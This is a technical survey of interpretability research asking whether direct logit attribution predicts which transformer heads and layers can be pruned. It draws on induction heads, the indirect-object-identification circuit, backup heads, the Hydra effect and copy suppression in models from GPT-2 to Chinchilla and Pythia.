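Leaving out all the virtual heads at once gives better evidence of their value than ablating them one at a time, because none can make up for another. But it measures their value only when the direct path and the single-head terms are already present. Loss is not a linear function of the logits, so restoring the terms in another order could change each group's share of the reduction in loss.

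The models' LayerNorm also complicates the comparison, because the procedure freezes only the attention patterns. In run 2, the second-layer heads read a stream without the first layer's outputs, so LayerNorm divides it by a different number than in the intact model, which changes the size of the single-head terms somewhat. The result also comes from one small model, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones.

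In this model, DLA misses little of what first-layer heads contribute through the content that later heads move. If removing a head left attention patterns unchanged, most first-layer heads with small direct contributions could be removed with little harm to the model's performance.

### Heads that matter through attention patterns

Removing a head changes the attention patterns of later heads, because each head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream. Queries and keys determine where a head attends, and values determine what it moves. Virtual heads cover only an earlier head's influence on a later head's values. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that freezing the attention patterns leaves out the earlier head's influence on queries and keys, which they call Q-composition and K-composition.

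The most powerful mechanism that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* reports in two-layer models is the *induction head*, which depends on K-composition. An induction head continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it attends from the second "cat" to "sat" and raises the logit of "sat". It must therefore find a word that came after "cat", but an attention score computed from the embeddings alone compares the current token only with the source token, not with the token before the source.

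A *previous-token head* in the first layer supplies the missing information. At every position, it copies information about the preceding token into the stream, so the stream at "sat" also carries information about "cat". The induction head uses this information in its keys. If the previous-token head $h_1$ puts all its attention one token back, the induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ includes the term

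$$(W_E\,t_i)^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\,t_{j-1},$$

where $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ combines the induction head's query and key matrices. Training makes this term large when the token before position $j$ matches the current token. The mechanism works for any tokens. On sequences of random tokens repeated three times, the induction heads still attended to the token that came next in the earlier copy.

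DLA gives the previous-token head no credit for this, because its useful output is at an earlier position, "sat". Without that output, the induction head can't find the match. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads without a match attend to the first token of the text and do nothing. Removing the previous-token head can therefore eliminate the induction head's whole contribution, which DLA credits to the induction head alone. The term importance analysis doesn't detect this dependence either, because with the attention pattern frozen, the induction head still attends to "sat".

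*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's researchers trained two-layer attention-only models, replaced a head's attention with an idealised version, and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Allowing matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

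Scherlis also reports that the previous-token head copies token information into a new subspace of the residual stream, and that the induction head's query–key matrix translates this information back. If the unembedding barely uses that subspace, the previous-token head contributes little directly to the logits, even at the final position. A DLA ranking would then put it among the first heads to remove.

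Elhage and colleagues initially underestimated how many first-layer heads influence later attention. They measured K-composition by the size of a matrix product relative to its factors,

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Their original diagram showed substantial composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. They later found a bug in their software, which had reordered matrix products in a way that preserves traces and eigenvalues but not this norm. The corrected diagram shows more composition. In particular, two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only this diagram, so the result for virtual heads stands, but at least one more first-layer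 head turned out to matter through attention.

### Ablating heads in small models

Olsson and colleagues ablated heads to find out how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it processes more of a text. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss at the 500th token and the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the improvement rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed.

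Their study covers 34 models and includes more than 50,000 head ablations, all done in the models with one to six layers. For the main results, they replaced a head's output with zeros but kept the attention patterns from the intact run. In an attention-only model, this removes every path through the head and leaves the other paths unchanged, except for the effect of normalisation. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads.

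This is good evidence that a large direct contribution can identify an important head. In these models the induction heads form in the last layer, so ablating one affects no later head and removes exactly its direct contribution before normalisation. Freezing the attention patterns makes no difference for these heads, but for a previous-token head it hides the most important effect of removal. The main results therefore don't show whether heads with small direct contributions are safe to remove.

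Another result shows why the choice of performance measure matters. Ablating most of the other heads seemed to *increase* in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens are predictable both from ordinary language statistics and from repetition in the text, so induction heads have more to contribute when an ablation damages the ordinary prediction. Suppose that removing a head raises the loss at token 50 from 4.0 to 4.2 and the loss at token 500 from 3.6 to 3.7. The measured improvement between the two positions grows from 0.4 to 0.5, so the head appears to hinder in-context learning even though removing it makes the model's predictions worse at both positions.

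For small models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues consider the ablations only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads nonlinearly, so the effect of removing one head is no longer a sum of contributions from separate paths. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their large models. In the 24- and 40-layer ones, most induction heads form in the first half of the network, where many later components can use or alter their output.

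One of these heads, in layer 7 of the 40-layer model, helps translate between English, French and German. It scores 0.85 for attending to the right token on repeated random sequences, but only 0.20 for copying, which means directly raising the logit of the token it attends to. On translated sentences, its direct contributions favour the correct translation overall, but it doesn't always raise the correct logit directly, even when it attends to the matching word in the other language. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers need to process its output first. Some early heads still have a strong direct effect. A head in layer 8 that matches more abstract patterns scores 0.69 on the same copying test.

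### Weight size and effect on the output

All these experiments require running the model. Elhage and colleagues also searched for important skip-trigrams using the weights alone, by looking for large entries in the multiplied-out matrices. They warned that a small entry can be misleading, since a head may have a weight of zero only because another head already attends to the same token and has the same effect.

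*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows that large entries can be misleading too. Turner and colleagues multiplied out a one-layer model with four attention heads and an MLP. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the MLP's output with more interpretable units, and kept the remaining error as a separate correction. The expansion turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits.

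The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to any logit raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Any effect this weight has makes the prediction slightly worse, but other paths usually give "utions" such a low score that the weight hardly matters. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". In other cases, a weight's size is a good indication of its effectiveness. For example, the largest weights from a feature that responds to Chinese text raise the scores of parts of Chinese characters, which improves predictions.

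Effectiveness was a far better guide to pruning than raw size. Removing the least effective 45% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.00015 nats, and removing 70% raised it by 0.01 nats. For comparison, the whole model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of a uniform guess. Since the experiment removed the weights together, most of them were redundant as a group, which is a stronger result than showing that each is dispensable alone.

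Effectiveness is related to DLA but answers a different question. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(sw)^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. The product $sw$ is the weight's direct contribution to the logit. DLA reports this contribution for a token that the analyst has chosen. Effectiveness squares it and weights it by how easily the token's probability can change. A contribution of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002, while a contribution of 0.2 to a token with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.005. The second contribution is ten times smaller but 25 times as effective.

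Effectiveness also covers weights that DLA leaves out because they affect the logits only indirectly. For a weight that influences an attention score, Turner and colleagues estimate how removing it would redistribute attention and how that would change the logits. Moving attention between two positions that supply the same information adds nothing to the weight's effectiveness. For a weight into a transcoder feature, they recompute the feature's activation without the weight, so they can detect a weight that keeps a feature inactive.

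Scoring each weight separately can miss cancellation. One feature responds mainly to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive incoming weights are from position embeddings. These inputs reach the feature both directly and through attention, and the two routes almost cancel, with one falling by about 0.99 when the other rises by 1. Replacing both routes with a constant should therefore change the feature much less than deleting one, which would leave the other uncancelled.

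A previous-token head matters because it changes where heads in later layers attend. The pruning experiment doesn't test this effect because this model has only one attention layer.

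## Circuit studies of single tasks

A circuit is a set of components that together produce one behaviour of a model. To find a circuit, researchers often start with the components that affect the logits directly, work backwards to the components those depend on, and test the result with ablations. Circuit studies therefore provide both direct effects and ablation results, but mostly for components that seem to matter.

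### The Mary-and-John circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John" in indirect object identification. They built prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the correct name's logit exceeded the other name's by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

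One can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that implement roughly this procedure. They tested the heads with mean ablation, taking the averages from prompts with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name is repeated.

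The table lists the heads by role. In "9.6", for example, 9 is the layer and 6 the head, both counted from zero. The last column shows the logit difference when the circuit runs without that group and with all other heads mean-ablated. With all 26 heads in place, it was 2.62 in these tests. (The paper's main result for the isolated circuit is higher, at 87% of the full model's 3.56.)

| Role | Heads | Function | Logit difference without them |
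|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the next position | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition using the previous-token heads | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the subject, "John" | 0.24 |
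| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output | 2.11 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to | 4.07 |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing | Not tested alone |

Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching to find the heads that affect the output directly. They ran the model on a three-name prompt, took one head's output at the last word, and inserted it into a normal run while holding all other heads at their original outputs. The MLPs and LayerNorm could still change, so the result includes some indirect effects that DLA leaves out. Inserting the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and inserting those of 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it.

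The team then used a projection like DLA's to find out what these heads write, multiplying each head's output by the unembedding vectors of the two names without the normalisation scale. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. In a separate test of copying, the input name was among each name mover's top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

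The negative name movers, unlike the name movers, lower the logit difference. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's confidence and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. If so, removing them could make the model worse at predicting text, even though it improves the logit difference on this task.

### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the ablated model and found that other heads, most of which had made small positive contributions before the ablation, now supplied most of the difference. They classified eight of these heads as backup name movers, using a 2% effect as the threshold, which they acknowledged was arbitrary.

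Before the ablation, four of the backups resembled weaker name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, so much of what they wrote cancelled in the logit difference. After the ablation, both negative heads opposed the right name less, and 10.7 began to support it. The model therefore recovered through both more support for "Mary" and less opposition to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, but they didn't test this. Similar self-repair occurs on general text.

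The order of removal strongly affects how important each head appears. Removing head 9.9 from the isolated circuit lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.26, and then removing 10.0 lowered it to 1.91. Removing 9.6 next raised it to 2.11, although 9.6 had one of the largest direct effects in the intact model. Removing six of the backup heads one by one then lowered it to 0.81. The six backups accounted for a loss of 1.30, compared with 0.51 for the three name movers, because the name movers were removed first.

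The backups can be removed if the name movers stay. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so replacing the other 131 heads with their averages barely changes the logit difference on this task. Most of those 131 heads have small direct effects, and for them a small direct effect correctly indicates redundancy, even when all of them are replaced at once. Of the 13 heads that remain, three are name movers. The other ten also have small direct effects, but most of the model's performance depends on them.

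### Heads that steer other heads

The four S-inhibition heads are the clearest example of heads whose importance DLA would underestimate. They write at the last word, so they could contribute directly to the logits, but none has a large direct effect. They attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and pass on information about which name is repeated and where it first appeared. The name movers use this information in their queries, which makes them attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

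To separate the two kinds of information, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, which have small direct effects, with outputs from altered prompts. When only the information about the name was wrong, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77. When only the information about the position was wrong, it fell to −0.99. When both were wrong, the name movers still copied a name, but it was the wrong one, and the logit difference fell to −3.16, almost exactly reversing the model's original preference.

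DLA attributes the result of this steering to the name movers. Deleting heads in order of direct contribution, smallest first, would remove the S-inhibition heads well before the name movers. In the isolated circuit, removing the S-inhibition heads leaves a logit difference of 0.24, whereas removing the name movers leaves 2.11. The previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads rank even lower, because their important outputs are at earlier positions.

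These numbers come from a circuit with every other head ablated, and the full model might have other ways to do the same work. To check this, Wang and colleagues also removed each class of heads from the full model, and found similar results. However, a search for less obvious combinations found some whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with gaps of up to 3.09. The 26 heads are therefore not the only ones that can contribute to the task.

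The MLP blocks were also hard to judge one at a time. Ablating any single block after the first did little harm, but with all eleven ablated together, the model scored the wrong name 1.1 higher than the right one.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small is much smaller than current models. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied DLA to Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. The model answered exam-style questions from the MMLU dataset with the letter A, B, C or D. For each head and MLP block, the team calculated the contribution to the correct letter's logit, holding the normalisation scale fixed, and subtracted the average contribution to the logits of all four letters.

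When contributions were averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of the 5,200 heads and MLP blocks (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. The team then measured the total effect of each of the 45 by replacing its output with the one it produced on another prompt and recording how much this raised the logit of the other prompt's right answer.

Total effects followed direct effects "only somewhat", and the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation but suggested that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong. Mixing activations from two prompts or holding the normalisation scale fixed could also have distorted the comparison.

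Head L24 H18 had a small direct effect but a very large total effect. It moves information from the text of the right answer to the last position, where later "correct letter" heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter. Its role is much like that of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2, a model several hundred times smaller.

The team measured total effects in this way only for the 45 components with the largest direct effects. They noticed L24 H18 because its direct effect, though small, was large enough to put it among the 45. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the other 5,155 components have small direct effects but large total effects, which we would need to know to use DLA for pruning.

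Inserting the outputs of all 45 components together recovered most of the model's performance on the second prompt. This doesn't make the other components redundant, because the inserted outputs depend on earlier components' work on that prompt. Without L24 H18 and similar heads, the correct-letter heads could no longer produce those outputs.

Total effects also varied a lot across prompts. Another head, L30 H26, had a median total effect of zero but a considerable effect on some prompts. On questions where the correct answer was B, almost all of the 45 components had negative total effects, which the team couldn't explain. They had considered dropping components with small total effects from their list, but kept them because the results were so inconsistent.

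Like the logit difference, this score leaves out components that raise the logits of all the candidate answers equally. In their early exploration, Lieberum and colleagues found several components that help the model answer with one of the four letters, regardless of which one is correct.

### Sudoku constraints

Two studies from 2026 use ablation to check DLA results for particular heads. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Each output token places one digit in one cell. As measured by DLA, certain middle-layer heads lower the logits of digits already in a row, column or box, and raise those of digits still missing from it.

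If so, ablating such a head should make illegal moves more likely. Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three of these heads separately and measured the logits of illegal moves in the part of the grid that each head specialises in. These logits rose by 1.43, 1.69 and 0.94, while those in comparable parts of the grid that the heads don't specialise in fell by 0.11 to 0.22. Later layers evidently didn't fully make up for the missing heads. However, Kniazev and Fijalkow chose heads with a clear direct role, so the experiment supports DLA as a way to find important heads but doesn't show whether heads with small contributions are redundant.

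Kniazev and Fijalkow also studied 91 neurons in the last MLP block, each of which activates when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Projecting a neuron's output weights through the unembedding showed an average boost of 3.00 to the logits of all nine digits in that cell, and almost no effect on other empty cells. They then took 1,000 boards with two such cells and ablated the neurons for the cell that the model was about to fill. The logit of the right digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59.

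The projection uses the neuron's weights without multiplying them by its activation, so the boost of 3.00 is per unit of activation. The pair had selected neurons whose average activation was at least 3 higher when the cell had one possible digit, which could explain most of the drop of 11.4. Only normalisation and the unembedding follow this block, so no later block could have amplified the boost.

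Whether these neurons look redundant depends on which logits we compare. They boost all nine digits in a cell by nearly the same amount, so the boost cancels in the logit difference between two of those digits. The neurons seem redundant for choosing the digit, because the model already ranks the right digit first within the cell in 98.77% of cases before the last MLP block. But they strongly affect which cell the model fills next.

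### Retrieval heads

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, looked for heads that retrieve information from long texts when the answer isn't a matter of copying the nearest matching words. A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower", for example, and raise the logit of "Yuki", the person the question is about. Each test text contains one relevant passage, called the needle. Let $\phi_j$ be a head's DLA term for source position $j$ and the right answer token, without the normalisation scale. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the text has $N$, the head's score is the average over answer tokens of

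$$\sum_{j\in\text{needle}}\phi_j-\frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\notin\text{needle}}\phi_j .$$

A head scores highly if it raises the right answer's logit mainly because of what it reads in the needle.

Gema and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads by replacing their query vectors with averages, so that the current prompt no longer determined where the heads attended. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 of these heads reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. Ablating 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which checks whether the token a head attends to matches the generated token, left the score at 0.292. Ablating random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Ablating the highest-scoring heads reduced scores to nearly zero in five of the six models tested and to about 0.1 in the sixth.

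The advantage over attention alone was less consistent. The team replaced $\phi_j$ in the score with the attention weight $\alpha_j$ and kept everything else the same. On Qwen3-8B, this version was less effective, leaving a ROUGE-L of 0.148 after 50 ablations. On Gemma-3-27B, it was more effective, reducing ROUGE-L to 0.118 after 20 ablations, compared with 0.369 for the projection.

Gema and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching in two models. This ranking shared only two of its top ten heads with the projection ranking in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore interpret the selected heads as important collectively.

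The random ablations suggest that most heads are dispensable for this task, even 50 at a time. This helps pruning but makes DLA harder to evaluate. If nearly any 50 heads can be removed safely, then safely removing 50 with small contributions is weak evidence that DLA identifies redundant heads. A stronger test would remove enough heads that random choices seriously hurt performance.

Gema and colleagues also ablated the heads with the most negative scores, and performance stayed close to the random control's. They describe these as heads that contribute strongly to the right answer from outside the needle. If so, a large direct contribution doesn't make a head necessary. But a head can also get a negative score by lowering the right answer's logit when it reads the needle, as GPT-2's negative name movers do with names. These negative-scoring heads may therefore include both kinds.

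### A different method with the same name

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, conclude that DLA is poorly suited to finding circuits. They studied a transformer that reads a set of data points and writes a formula to fit them, one symbol at a time. To find a circuit for the sine symbol, they replaced all the components they were studying with their averages and then restored them one by one, beginning with those ranked most important. The first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of them to approach its original performance.

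However, this ranking came from ablations. van Breda and Acar use "direct logit attribution" to mean patching out one component at a time and measuring the change in the logit, which gives the component's total effect. They didn't project any outputs through the unembedding, so their result is not evidence against DLA as defined here. DLA couldn't rank these components anyway, because they belong to an encoder that feeds a separate decoder, and only the decoder's components add their outputs directly to the sum that produces the logits.

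The experiment shows that ranking components by single ablations can fail to identify a small group that works without the others. This result may partly reflect the large size of the circuits in this model. With mean ablation, the pair's search method found sine circuits of 52 and 57 components, and their circuits for all symbols used between 40% and 78% of the components studied. If a circuit that large works only when nearly complete, the first 50 components might bring little improvement even in the best order.

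### Components that are idle on one task

Results from a single task can't establish that a component is redundant for the model as a whole. When Gema and colleagues ablated their retrieval heads, the models could still do simple arithmetic and answer factual questions from memory. The heads would have looked redundant if they had been tested only on such questions. But ablating the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which both require information from a long text.

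Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, compared tasks within GPT-2. They trained a mask to select which components kept their normal outputs and which received outputs from an altered prompt. For indirect object identification, the mask removed 76.4% of the 144 heads, leaving 34. For a task in which the model completed a date range with a later year, it removed 93.8%, leaving nine. At least 25 heads in the first circuit were therefore missing from the second.

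Haider and colleagues also write that most MLP blocks are essential for identifying the indirect object, while most can be removed for the date task. Their main results don't support such a sharp contrast, because the mask removed half of the MLP blocks for both tasks. The difference between the tasks is clearer for heads and individual neurons.

The backup name movers contribute little in ordinary Mary-and-John sentences, but Wang and colleagues found that most of the name movers, including the backups, affect the logit of the correct next token when a sequence of random tokens repeats. They think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and expect apparent redundancy to be more common when researchers study only a small part of what a model has learned to do. Lieberum and colleagues found largely the same important components in Chinchilla on a second, artificial set of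 multiple-choice questions, but they didn't test what those components do on ordinary text.

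## Measured ablations compared with direct contributions

Circuit studies mostly ablate components that already look important for one task. To test whether direct contributions predict how much removing a component hurts performance in general, researchers have to ablate layers or heads across the whole network and compare the measured effects with the direct contributions. Several teams have done this, and removal often hurts performance less than the direct contribution suggests, because other parts of the model partly compensate.

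### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Their 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements, and each stopped just before the fact, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For every attention and MLP layer, they computed the direct contribution to the logit of the model's top-ranked token, with the normalisation scale fixed. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, using 15 replacements, and measured how far the same logit fell.

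For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect the fall to be at least as large, since ablation also removes input that later layers may need. The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

To find the cause, the team recomputed the direct contributions of all later layers in the ablated model. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Some late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, also lowered it less once the ablated attention layer stopped promoting it.

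McGrath and colleagues calculated the total compensation for each ablation by adding up the changes in all later layers' direct contributions. In the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Removing an attention layer that contributed 2 to the top logit would therefore lower that logit by only about 0.6. The relationship between direct effect and compensation was strongest at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance and almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers.

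Ablating the early layers had large total effects, although their direct effects were close to zero, so pruning the layers with the smallest DLA scores first would start with some of the most damaging removals. If the model had recovered the same 70% of the loss after each ablation, DLA would have overstated the damage from each removal but still ranked the layers correctly.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2's backup heads might come from dropout, but this Chinchilla model compensates for ablations despite training without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would favour networks that can work without them.

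### Ablating single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated attention heads one at a time on general text. They used Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. For most of these they used a million tokens from The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

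$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. On unrelated text a head's output usually contributes almost nothing to the correct token, so the second term is roughly minus the original direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

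Self-repair can also be negative for a head that helps, so that ablating the head does more damage than the loss of its direct contribution alone. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and leave it aside. Underestimating the damage is the more dangerous error when pruning a model, because removing a component with a small direct contribution can then do a lot of damage.

A plot for Pythia-1B compares each head's average direct effect with the average change in the logit when that head is ablated. If nothing else in the model responded to an ablation, every head would lie on the line where the change equals minus the direct effect. Many heads with positive direct effects lay between that line and zero, so ablating them lowered the logit by less than direct logit attribution (DLA) predicts. This was true even of heads in the last layer. Pythia models run the attention and MLP blocks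 of a layer in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm could compensate for those heads.

The averages hide a lot of variation. In Pythia-410M, the repair for a single head could range from almost none of its direct effect on one token to more than all of it on another, where ablating the head raised the logit of the right answer. Head L20H14 (layer 20, head 14) had substantial direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda picked the four heads in this comparison by hand, so the plots show that such heads exist but not how common they are.

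Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens. Rushing and Nanda therefore compared self-repair across models by averaging it over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was highest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model, and the amount varied widely between heads. This selection suits a study of self-repair, but it leaves out the tokens where a head's direct effect is small, which matter most for testing redundancy.

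### Normalisation and a few strong neurons

When an ablation shrinks the normalisation scale, every remaining contribution to the logit grows. If the correct token has a logit of 10 and the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, shrinking the scale by about 2% restores almost two fifths of the head's contribution.

Ablating a head that strongly promotes the correct token tends to shrink the scale, because the head's output usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream. For head L11H2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the scale fell in 90.66% of cases under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been contributing positively to it.

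Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They divided the repair due to normalisation by the direct effect on each token, then limited each ratio to between 0 and 100%. This limit has a large influence on the average. For example, two tokens with repair of −50% and +50% would average 25% instead of zero. The paper also describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. Rushing and Nanda advise reading the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement.

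They don't give the overall share of compensation that comes from MLP neurons, but their examples show that a handful of neurons can account for much of it. When they ablated head L30H8 in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. On average, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation.

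Different neurons repair the effect of an ablated head on different prompts. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. Perhaps 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly, and many of these changes cancelled out. An engineer therefore can't protect the repair mechanism by keeping a short fixed list of neurons.

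### Copy suppression

Some attention heads also compensate for an ablation by lowering the correct token's logit less. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a token the model is about to predict if that token appeared earlier in the text. In the Mary-and-John prompt, the name movers first write a signal for "Mary" into the residual stream. This signal enters the query of a copy-suppression head, which then attends to the earlier "Mary" and writes a vector that lowers its logit. If an experimenter removes the name movers' signal from the head's input, the head attends about equally to both names and loses much of its suppressing effect on "Mary".

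Suppose a name mover contributes 1.0 to the logit difference and the suppression it triggers contributes −0.4. Removing the name mover also removes the suppression, so the logit difference falls by only 0.6, even though no other head has begun to copy the name. DLA gives both contributions correctly for the intact model, but it doesn't show that the suppression depends on the name mover.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much this release contributes to repair. They zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with those that had the largest direct contributions, and split the result as follows:

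$$\text{drop in logit difference} = D - R - B - N .$$

Here $D$ is the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads, $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.51 came from the other heads and MLP layers and 0.32 from weaker copy suppression, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. The copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model, so the ablation had already removed most of their suppression.

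### Repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on six Pythia models, choosing the ablations so that each model lost roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They repeated the test while holding the outputs of the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original values.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Drop in logit difference | Drop with these responses blocked |
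|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

In the three smaller models, removing the heads slightly increased the preference for the right name. In the three larger ones, more than half of the lost contribution reached the output. This difference arises partly because the larger models have less copy suppression for the ablation to reduce. Copy suppression lowers the logit difference by about 1.1 in the 410M model but by only 0.2 in the 12B model.

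Backup heads still respond in the 12B model. Blocking the main ones while leaving copy suppression intact raised the drop from 0.581 to 0.878. However, the direct contributions of all the remaining heads outside the copy-suppression set rose by only 0.07 in total. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel when many heads react, but they haven't tested this.

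These results come from templated name prompts, so they don't establish that large models repair less in general. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model, using different prompts and whole-layer ablations. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the opposite trend for induction heads. Mean-ablating the five heads with the strongest induction attention removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit that models got from repeated context, and the two lowest figures came from GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. This could equally mean that backups take over or that many heads were already doing the same work. In Pythia-2.8B, the wider community around the top five contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and ablating all 443 removed 97.1% of the benefit.

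### What repair means for a redundancy ranking

In the smaller Pythia models, a head can have a large direct contribution and still be removable. Ranking by DLA would keep such heads, which does no damage but leaves the model larger than necessary. An engineer who removes them has to keep the components that compensate, including copy-suppression heads that appear harmful in the intact model.

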